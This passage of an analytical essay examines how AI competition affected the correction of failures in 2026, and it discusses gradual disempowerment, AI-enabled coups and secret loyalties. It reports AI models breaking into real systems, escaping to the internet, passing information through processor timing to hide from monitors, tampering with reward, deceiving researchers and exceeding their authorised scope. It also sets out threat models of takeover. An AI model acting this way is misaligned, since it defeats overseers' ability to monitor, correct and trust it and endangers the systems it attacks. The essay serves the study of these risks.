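Law and liability can reduce this problem. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first but don't seem to abandon safety, perhaps because regulation and lawsuits make carelessness expensive. Having several developers may even help. A regulator can close one company without depriving everyone of AI, and customers can move to a safer product. A company's rivals also have little reason to keep its failures secret.

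### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, the leading developers had failures serious enough to test society's ability to correct them, and weaker formal commitments to stopping than before. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

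OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also cites early evidence that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking as a reason for caution. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra met its "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged that its new safeguards made Astra safe enough to release.

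Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed its concern the day after concluding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability.

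After Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, it paused outside companies' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Competitors kept going, and Anthropic launched a new model two days into the pause, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI kept releasing models too, launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same week, according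 to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled another release, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, and Gangwar adds that it had reportedly tried to deceive researchers. Google announced a new model that week, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

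| Trigger | Response | What continued regardless |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks and holds back its largest run until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| Anthropic finds that its models broke into real systems (July) | Anthropic pauses hacking tests, and riskier training for several weeks | Lower-risk training |
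| OpenAI finds that Astra may have Critical hacking ability (August) | OpenAI delays parts of its development and restricts its most advanced hacking functions | Release of GPT-6 Astra in September |
| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet (September) | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, then resumes it without internet access | Release of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in tests (September) | OpenAI cancels the release | Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
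| Concern about the safety of advanced AI (September) | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | Development of new models |

### Which steps of the loop worked?

Detection was often late. OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not warn it of misalignment this severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap in Anthropic's monitoring, a separate safeguard that did not cover some conversations for eleven months.

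Companies contained the incidents once they noticed them, and none of the models secured lasting power. But the September escape came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run under new safety requirements. OpenAI then searched harder for weaknesses by telling teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes agents in separate environments exchanging information without a network connection, through tiny differences in a processor's timing. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

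Changes in practice were the most successful part of the loop. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training frontier models offline, with stored copies of web pages instead of internet access. After finding that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, Anthropic added monitors that block escape attempts before they run. It also now asks outside testers to check that each task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

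Anthropic also tried to find the cause by training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several models already on sale, did not misbehave as much. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce much worse behaviour, although another AI simulated all the results of the model's actions. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause. Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training tasks during a review that spring, but some flawed tasks stayed in use because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings.

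Outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

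It is unclear whether the changes have lowered the risk overall. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model on 1 September, and within a month it had cancelled Astra's successor for exceeding its authority. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. The models may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have learned more about them, in which case the higher estimate would itself be a small success for the process of finding and correcting failures.

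### What has the law changed?

Law moved much more slowly. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press titled its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

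By early December, the accord had deadlines but was still not legally binding. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The first deadline falls more than five months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI released several new models in the meantime.

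The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed other parts of the Act, which cover AI in uses such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement took effect on 27 July, less than a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so lawmakers had agreed on it before they could learn from the incident.

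Some American states also have binding rules. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Other states did less. A Utah bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, but it failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May. The federal attempts to override state laws had so far come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency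 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress may change this in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would originally have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers that month, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Public concern seems to have reached politicians, but it has not yet produced a federal law.

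Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill and plans to reintroduce it, objects to a proposal to block state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint also applies to ordinary legislation, since a law that takes a year or two to pass will govern models very different from the ones that prompted it.

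### Did rivalry speed up correction or slow it down?

Having more than one developer helped with detection. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and accepts that the disclosure prompted its investigation. Anthropic also used details that OpenAI had published to design its own simulations. The Office of Rep. Casar argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its April break-in might have stayed hidden for much longer.

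Competition probably made the pauses shorter and narrower, though it didn't prevent them. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so an 11-day pause uses up more than a fifth of it and a two-month pause would use it all up. The comparison is rough, because a company can keep doing research while it pauses training. Still, it suggests why developers could pause for a week or two but might hesitate to pause for longer. Anthropic's decision to make pausing depend on its lead is more direct evidence that competition affects how willing developers are to pause.

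OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals were launching new models, which is some evidence that a company can hold back a release despite competition. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up less by cancelling an update than it would have by going without a flagship. The pressure to release may be stronger when a company has fallen behind.

We don't know what a single developer would have done. It could have paused for months without losing customers to a competitor, but it would have had less reason to admit that anything was wrong.

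The companies seem to think they need to slow down together. Anthropic says that preventing a race to the bottom across the industry, unlike a company's own decision to put safety before speed, requires verifiable coordination between government and industry. The accord is a limited step in that direction. It gives all six signatories the same deadlines for audits and controls, so none loses much ground to the others by complying. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and no Chinese developer has signed it. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by enough that the signatories could probably slow down a little together before anyone outside the accord caught up.

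## Can competition disempower humans when no AI seizes power?

Some researchers think humans could lose power to AI without any failure obvious enough to prompt a correction. Companies and governments would hand work to AI bit by bit, each time for a sensible reason, until people had no real influence left. This process, called gradual disempowerment, doesn't require any AI to seek power or turn against people. Competition among companies, countries and AI systems is one of its main causes.

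### Two early stories

Christiano described a version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. Reported crime, for example, is much easier to measure than actual crime. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might at first catch more burglars, but later hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world.

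People would repair such problems as they found them, but the repairs would eventually become too complicated for human judgement and would themselves depend on easily measured goals. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

He calls this "going out with a whimper" and describes a second danger that could follow. Some AI systems might want influence for its own sake and do well in training because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures that left these systems in control.

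Both parts of Christiano's story assume that people have failed to build AI systems that try to do what their users want, and neither part depends much on how many systems there are. He thinks influence-seeking is dangerous whether it arises inside one computer or across a whole economy, although a messy economy gives it more opportunities.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, gives competition a much larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, several companies sell software that can manage a firm's staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities and other industries trade mostly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their last workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people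 many goods very cheaply.

Governments struggle to follow what these firms are doing. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose economic importance. Competition law doesn't help, because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The firms then gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

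Critch tells the story several times, changing which jobs disappear first and whether banks automate or firms stop using them, but it always ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If competition is driving automation, closing one company or fixing its AI won't stop it, because another company will automate in its place. Critch therefore wants both to reduce competitive pressure and to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside.

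In a faster version, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and agree to divide the planet among themselves to avoid a fight. Critch accepts that a single dominant power could do this too, but he thinks several powers may be more likely to do it, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

Like *AI 2027*, these stories show how something could happen but are little evidence that it will. They also rely on some misalignment, not just competition, because the firms' real objectives came from training, are opaque, and only loosely resemble what anyone wanted.

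### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both influences will weaken.
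4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one will spread to the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough from what people want, humans will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not survive.

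The second claim is the most important. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee, although few of the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it care about them personally. They can buy it because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their work. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook how much the need for their work protects them, because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

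They make similar arguments about culture and the state. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but it could survive without living followers if AI systems spread it. Even a dictator has so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow him.

Taxes show how the steps fit together. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on what people earn and spend. A general strike that halved that $80 billion would cost the government $40 billion. Later, AI does most of the work, and $90 billion of the $100 billion comes from taxes on AI companies' profits. A strike that halved the remaining $10 billion would cost the government only $5 billion.

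The government now has less reason to listen to strikers, or to pay for schools, since educated workers no longer bring in much revenue. It can also replace police officers and officials with AI systems that are cheaper and don't refuse orders. If it keeps people in these jobs, it may fall behind a neighbouring country that doesn't.

To support people without wages, the government might pay everyone an income out of its AI taxes. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Citizens would depend on the government for money, while the government would get nearly all of its revenue from AI companies instead of from them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and voters. Elections might continue, but voters would find it harder to choose anything the companies strongly opposed.

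Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument with the example of "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar revenue. Such states can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less tax from them, and they can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, has remained a democracy. This suggests that such institutions can survive this kind of revenue if they predate it. Norway is only a partial test, since it still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

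People could lose influence this way without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and the second is a kind of incapacitation.

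### Why rivalry makes it worse

A simple calculation shows how competition could disempower people. Suppose firms that keep humans in charge of important decisions grow by 5% a year, while firms that leave those decisions to AI grow by 15%. If the human-led firms start with 90% of the economy, they will have about half of it after 24 years and 9% after 50. By then they will also be more than eleven times as large as when they started, so their owners may not feel that anything has gone wrong.

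A government could prevent this by taxing the automated firms until they grew no faster than the others. But its economy would then grow more slowly than that of a country without the tax, and it would fall behind that country just as the other firms would have fallen behind the automated ones. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes of this kind, along with rules that require human oversight, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps and think success would depend on international coordination. A world government would not have this problem, because there would be no other countries to overtake it.

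This is nearly the reverse of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for many AIs, in which aligned systems might protect humans even if they made up only a tenth of the total. If protecting humans takes resources that rivals spend on growth, the aligned systems' share may soon shrink.

However, rivalry is only part of the danger. A world government whose AI systems did all the work would need its citizens no more than a small country with similar systems would. With no rivals, it could leave people in charge without falling behind, but it would also lose little by ignoring them. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about competition, but it doesn't show that people would be safer under a single ruler.

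The AI systems might have very modest goals. Bales notes that many systems with narrow goals, if they coordinated, might sometimes act like one system with a broad goal. Even without coordination, their small demands could add up. For example, ten thousand systems might each have the task of buying next month's electricity for one data centre. None would have a larger goal, but together they could outbid households every month.

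### Would aligned AIs warn people in time?

The most common objection is that good AI advisers would keep competition from disempowering people. In the comment thread *gradual disempowerment*, one critic argues that if AI systems reliably did what individual users wanted, at little extra cost, people would ask them what was likely to happen. A company's board that learned it was about to lose control would then choose a different arrangement out of self-interest. The critic adds that the board could even let AI make all of the company's decisions, because what matters is who gets to spend the profits.

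Christiano had raised a similar objection to Critch's story. He argued that AI chief executives aligned with their shareholders would recognise that things were going badly for humans and coordinate to stop it. An aligned company could automate completely and trade with the production web, but still use its wealth as its owners wished.

One of the paper's authors calls the objection a good one, but replies that much depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is very hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". This seems right. Every firm in the growth example could have an honest AI adviser that predicted the outcome but also warned, correctly, that the firm would lose most of its market if it held back alone. Good advice would help only if the firms could make and enforce an agreement. AI might make that much easier, but an agreement among the firms in one country would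 not end competition between countries.

Another commenter doubts that people would always want good advice, since they may prefer an AI that respects their existing beliefs or helps them get what they want this year. If only half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race, the race will continue.

A more optimistic commenter points out that people who ignore good advice will lose influence mainly to people who take it. Even if only 1% of humans listened, humanity would keep perhaps a hundredth of the influence it could have had, which is bad but not a total loss. These commenters seem to be addressing different problems, since a few sensible people may be enough to keep some wealth in human hands, while a treaty may need nearly everyone.

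The critic who started the argument thinks much of the disagreement is about whether staying in control means a one-time loss or permanently slower growth. If two groups of companies start out equal in size, and the careful group gives up a fifth of its resources once and then grows as fast as the other, its share falls from 50% to 44% and stays there. But if it grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 15%, its share falls to 21% after fifty years and keeps falling. Permanently slower growth seems likely if people insist on understanding every important decision, since they can't think as fast as AI, but less likely if they can trust AI systems to act for them.

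It also matters whose interests the AIs serve. Another co-author replies that companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and use most AI systems, and that even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. An AI loyal to a government might agree that people were losing control but refuse to help them reform the government, because the AI's overseers would object. The critic expects that powerful people would ask for better advice before their own organisations misled them.

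### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

If powerful people could protect their own interests, the result might be extreme inequality rather than all humans losing power. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. Humans would stop earning wages, but those with capital would receive the income that AI produced. If AIs earned wages, competition among easily copied systems might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them.

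Davidson thinks people with most of the money would also have a lot of influence over culture through what they buy. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful countries and AI companies would all lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. They would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a total loss of human power in a world that had solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

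Others are more worried, though partly about different outcomes. A commenter in *gradual disempowerment* sees about a 40% chance of something like gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy, and about a 10% chance of a direct takeover by scheming AIs. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction. These are all personal guesses, and the 40% includes the outcome that Davidson thinks is more likely.

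Owning capital may not be enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were also human, though, so the example doesn't explain how humans as a whole could lose power.

For that to happen, AIs would probably need to own wealth or control it in practice. One of the paper's authors thinks AI rights are the most important issue here, and expects AIs' current lack of rights to be the first of a critic's listed safeguards to fail. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property to make peace more attractive, but the same rights could let AIs become rich legally, especially if they saved more than people did. In an example of Christiano's, misaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and uses all of them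 to influence the future, while humans use only a tenth of their 99% that way, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano thinks this kind of advantage would be a one-off, and a majority could take some of it back by taxing savers.

AIs might also control wealth that people still legally own, as the AI advisers in Christiano's story do by manipulating investors. But that requires the advisers to be misaligned, as Davidson says.

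After making these objections, Davidson tries to build a better version of the argument, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either, and businesses that use them freely do better than those that don't. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AIs are entitled to spend resources on their own projects, or that nobody needs to care about what happens in twenty years. People who disagree use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

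This version depends heavily on there being many competitors, because the most permissive ones win. But Davidson suspects that AI would not stay half-aligned for long, because people would meanwhile set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Reasonably well-aligned systems would probably help finish solving it. If the systems were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be ordinary power-seeking.

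Even a small group that kept power could probably afford to support everyone else. One commenter estimates that feeding all humans costs around 1% of world GDP. Another replies that people want to live at least as well as they do now, which would take roughly all of today's GDP. If the economy grew twentyfold and prices stayed the same, that would be about 5% of GDP. But an investor may prefer a company that spends nothing on people, and AI systems could make food much more expensive by bidding up the price of land and energy. Whether people lived well would therefore depend on whether somebody with power was willing and able to pay for it without losing to a competitor.

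Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is weaker against the claim that nearly all would, which is what "human disempowerment" means in the dispute about polarity. It can also be unclear whether any humans still hold power. The author who discusses coordination costs imagines a government using an AGI whose instructions are a muddled compromise. Rival factions keep editing them, and the AGI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. It would be hard to say whether people or the institution ruled that country.

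Davidson also thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, with better evidence and more capable AI to help them. They would have more time than in a sudden takeover. But without an incident as obvious as the Hugging Face attack, they might not agree that anything needed correcting, and they would be losing influence while they argued. In the tax example, limiting the AI companies would be much easier while they paid a tenth of the government's revenue than when they paid nine-tenths.

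### How much work has passed to AI?

If the argument is right, we should see companies first give AI more work and then more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking this by measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The available figures are cruder because they only record whether a firm uses AI, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as much as one that has automated its management. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Most firms still reported no use.

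AI companies have gone much further. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not an independent measure. An AI developer is also likely to automate its work earlier than most firms, which makes it a poor guide to the rest of the economy. But decisions about AI research may matter more than most, because they affect later AI systems.

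People still supervise the work that Claude leads. If they understand it and can stop it, they could keep control even if Claude led all of the work. It would be a worse sign if Anthropic supervised less because a competitor had.

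## Does it matter if people, not AIs, hold the power?

AI systems that never disobeyed their owners could still help a few people take power from everyone else. Suppose the head of an AI company uses a million obedient systems to gain permanent control of the world's armies, banks and governments. Nearly everyone would lose any say in how civilisation develops, even though a human would rule the world and no AI would have gained power that its designers didn't intend it to have.

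### Which humans?

Carlsmith argues that what matters is whether humans still have a share of power, but this doesn't settle how bad this outcome would be. Humans have all the power if "humans" means the species, but if it means people in general, about eight billion of them have lost it. Carlsmith doesn't have to choose between these readings, because he is concerned with disempowerment by AI systems that people have lost control of. He counts countries and companies as human agents, though he notes that this doesn't necessarily make them harmless.

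His argument about polarity applies when misaligned AIs hold all the power, because humans then have none, however many AIs share it. It doesn't carry over to a few people holding all the power, because dividing that power among more people leaves fewer people without any.

The number of poles doesn't determine how many people hold power. A world divided among five equally strong dictators would be multipolar with only five people in power, while a democratic world republic would be unipolar but could give every adult a vote. It is also unclear how many people must share power before it is no longer true that "nearly all" humans lack it. A ruling party with 80 million members would still exclude 99% of humanity.

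Power is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. People without a vote also have some influence as long as their rulers need them to work and obey.

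### Coups without soldiers

A coup doesn't always need many people. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups can win if they persuade or frighten everyone else into staying out. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

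*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this protection. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

One danger is that the systems openly obey a single leader. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because war seems likely. Their developers train them to follow the law and to obey the president, but don't specify what to do when the two conflict. If the president orders them to close the legislature, they may do it. With human soldiers, the president would have had to consider beforehand that they might refuse.

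Another danger is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass that loyalty on to their successors. If one of these models later designed or ran military systems, he could take command of forces he had no official connection to. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but only in crude ways that are easy to detect. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting. This is far from an army of robots, but a secretly loyal model could already give bad advice in important places.

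Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could hack other people's military robots, or use automated factories to build an army in secret. Forethought notes that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research became much faster, those months could give them an enormous lead.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's work on coups, thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with her, elections, laws and the threat of strikes might still exist but have little effect on people with vast AI workforces.

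### Would it be permanent?

Most dictators eventually die or lose their supporters. A dictator with enough AI systems could use them to replace even his closest allies, and the systems could keep carrying out his wishes after he died. If he ruled the whole world, no foreign power could remove him.

However, seizing one government would not give someone control of the world. 80,000 Hours suggests that a country with a large lead in AI might become dominant by outgrowing the others. For example, if it started with a quarter of the world economy and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would have about 99% after 25 years. In practice this would be harder, because the country would have to forgo some trade and stop its technology from spreading. 80,000 Hours thinks it would need to start with more than half of the world economy.

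The ruler's AI systems might also be less obedient than they seem. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because he would have to trust the systems and would have few people to help control them. A human seizure of power might therefore lead to an AI takeover.

### One AI project or several?

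If the main danger is that a few people will control the best AI, having several developers seems safer. But they may race each other and neglect safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this trade-off by comparing a single merged project with several competing ones.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. The benefit might be modest, because governments could regulate the companies instead, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, and so have more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and American politicians who justified a merger as the way to beat China would find it hard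 to call for a pause.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be harder to steal from. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money for security, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew much larger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

The effect of a single AI project on the concentration of power is easier to predict. The project would have no competitors with the expertise to find a secret loyalty in its models, and little commercial reason to sell its best ones. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so a secret loyalty or a software flaw could affect all their systems at once. If there were several developers, each could use its models to monitor the others' models.

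Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher could accept most of Forethought's analysis and reach the opposite conclusion.

For example, suppose a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk that a few people seize power by five percentage points. If both outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if the risk of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 25%. The merger would cut a 10% takeover risk by only two percentage points, which is less than the five it adds to the other risk, but it would cut a 40% takeover risk by eight.

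The design of the projects may matter more than their number. A single project could train the models but let many companies adapt and sell them, and it could answer to courts and legislators as well as to the president. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because the people running the project might ignore them once they had enough power. Those people would find it harder to get rid of competitors. But a government could also regulate several projects badly and end up with a race between them and weak safeguards.

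Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers another option, in which several governments develop AGI together. There would be one developer, but no single president could use the AGI against everyone else without the other governments having a chance to object. To stop him, they would need real control over the chips and models, not just seats on a committee.

### When many people own obedient AIs

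More projects could also mean more people who can order an attack. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines many owners whose AGIs follow orders and can improve themselves. Any owner could tell their AGI to hide, build underground factories and develop new weapons until it could win by surprise. The losers would have no chance to retaliate, so the post compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

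That comparison fits owners who want to rule the world, but most people might prefer peace to victory and attack only out of fear. Suppose an owner values peace at 80, victory at 60 and defeat at 0. If only one side attacks, it wins. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 30 to the owner. The owner should wait if the chance of the rival attacking is below 40%.

Having more rivals makes this fear more reasonable. An owner facing one rival with a 5% chance of attacking should wait, but with ten such rivals, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40%, and even an owner who wanted peace might strike first. The comparison is rough, because fighting ten rivals is different from fighting one, but it shows how a large group could become dangerous even if each member were fairly peaceful.

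The post notes that people have so far survived a nuclear standoff among nine countries. It concludes that a handful of governments with obedient superintelligences might also survive for a time, but would need new ways to coordinate to survive indefinitely.

The case for having few owners is strongest if attack is much easier than defence. Suppose AI could be used to design a weapon that could kill everyone and that nobody can defend against, and each owner has an independent 0.1% chance per year of using it. Over 50 years, the risk of extinction is about 5% with one owner, 22% with five and 99% with a hundred. But as training AI became cheaper, the existing owners would need extensive surveillance, and perhaps force, to stop everyone else from building a comparable system. This would give them great power over other people. If defenders could instead prepare for the likely attacks, for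 example by stockpiling vaccines and securing software, there would be less reason to accept the owners having that power.

Having several rulers instead of one would provide some protection against bad values. Suppose each ruler has an independent 30% chance of being benevolent. The chance that nobody lives under a benevolent ruler is 70% with one ruler, but 17% with five who divide the world equally. On average, 30% of people would have a benevolent ruler in either case, but with five, one ruler's mistake would be less likely to affect everyone. People might also learn from the differences between rulers. 80,000 Hours worries that a small group would make its own moral blind spots permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians might have done had they been able to.

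### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

How much risk of human rule we should accept to avoid AI rule depends partly on which would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking a human ruler would be worse. He points out that developers reward AI models for being kind and honest and can monitor them closely, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty.

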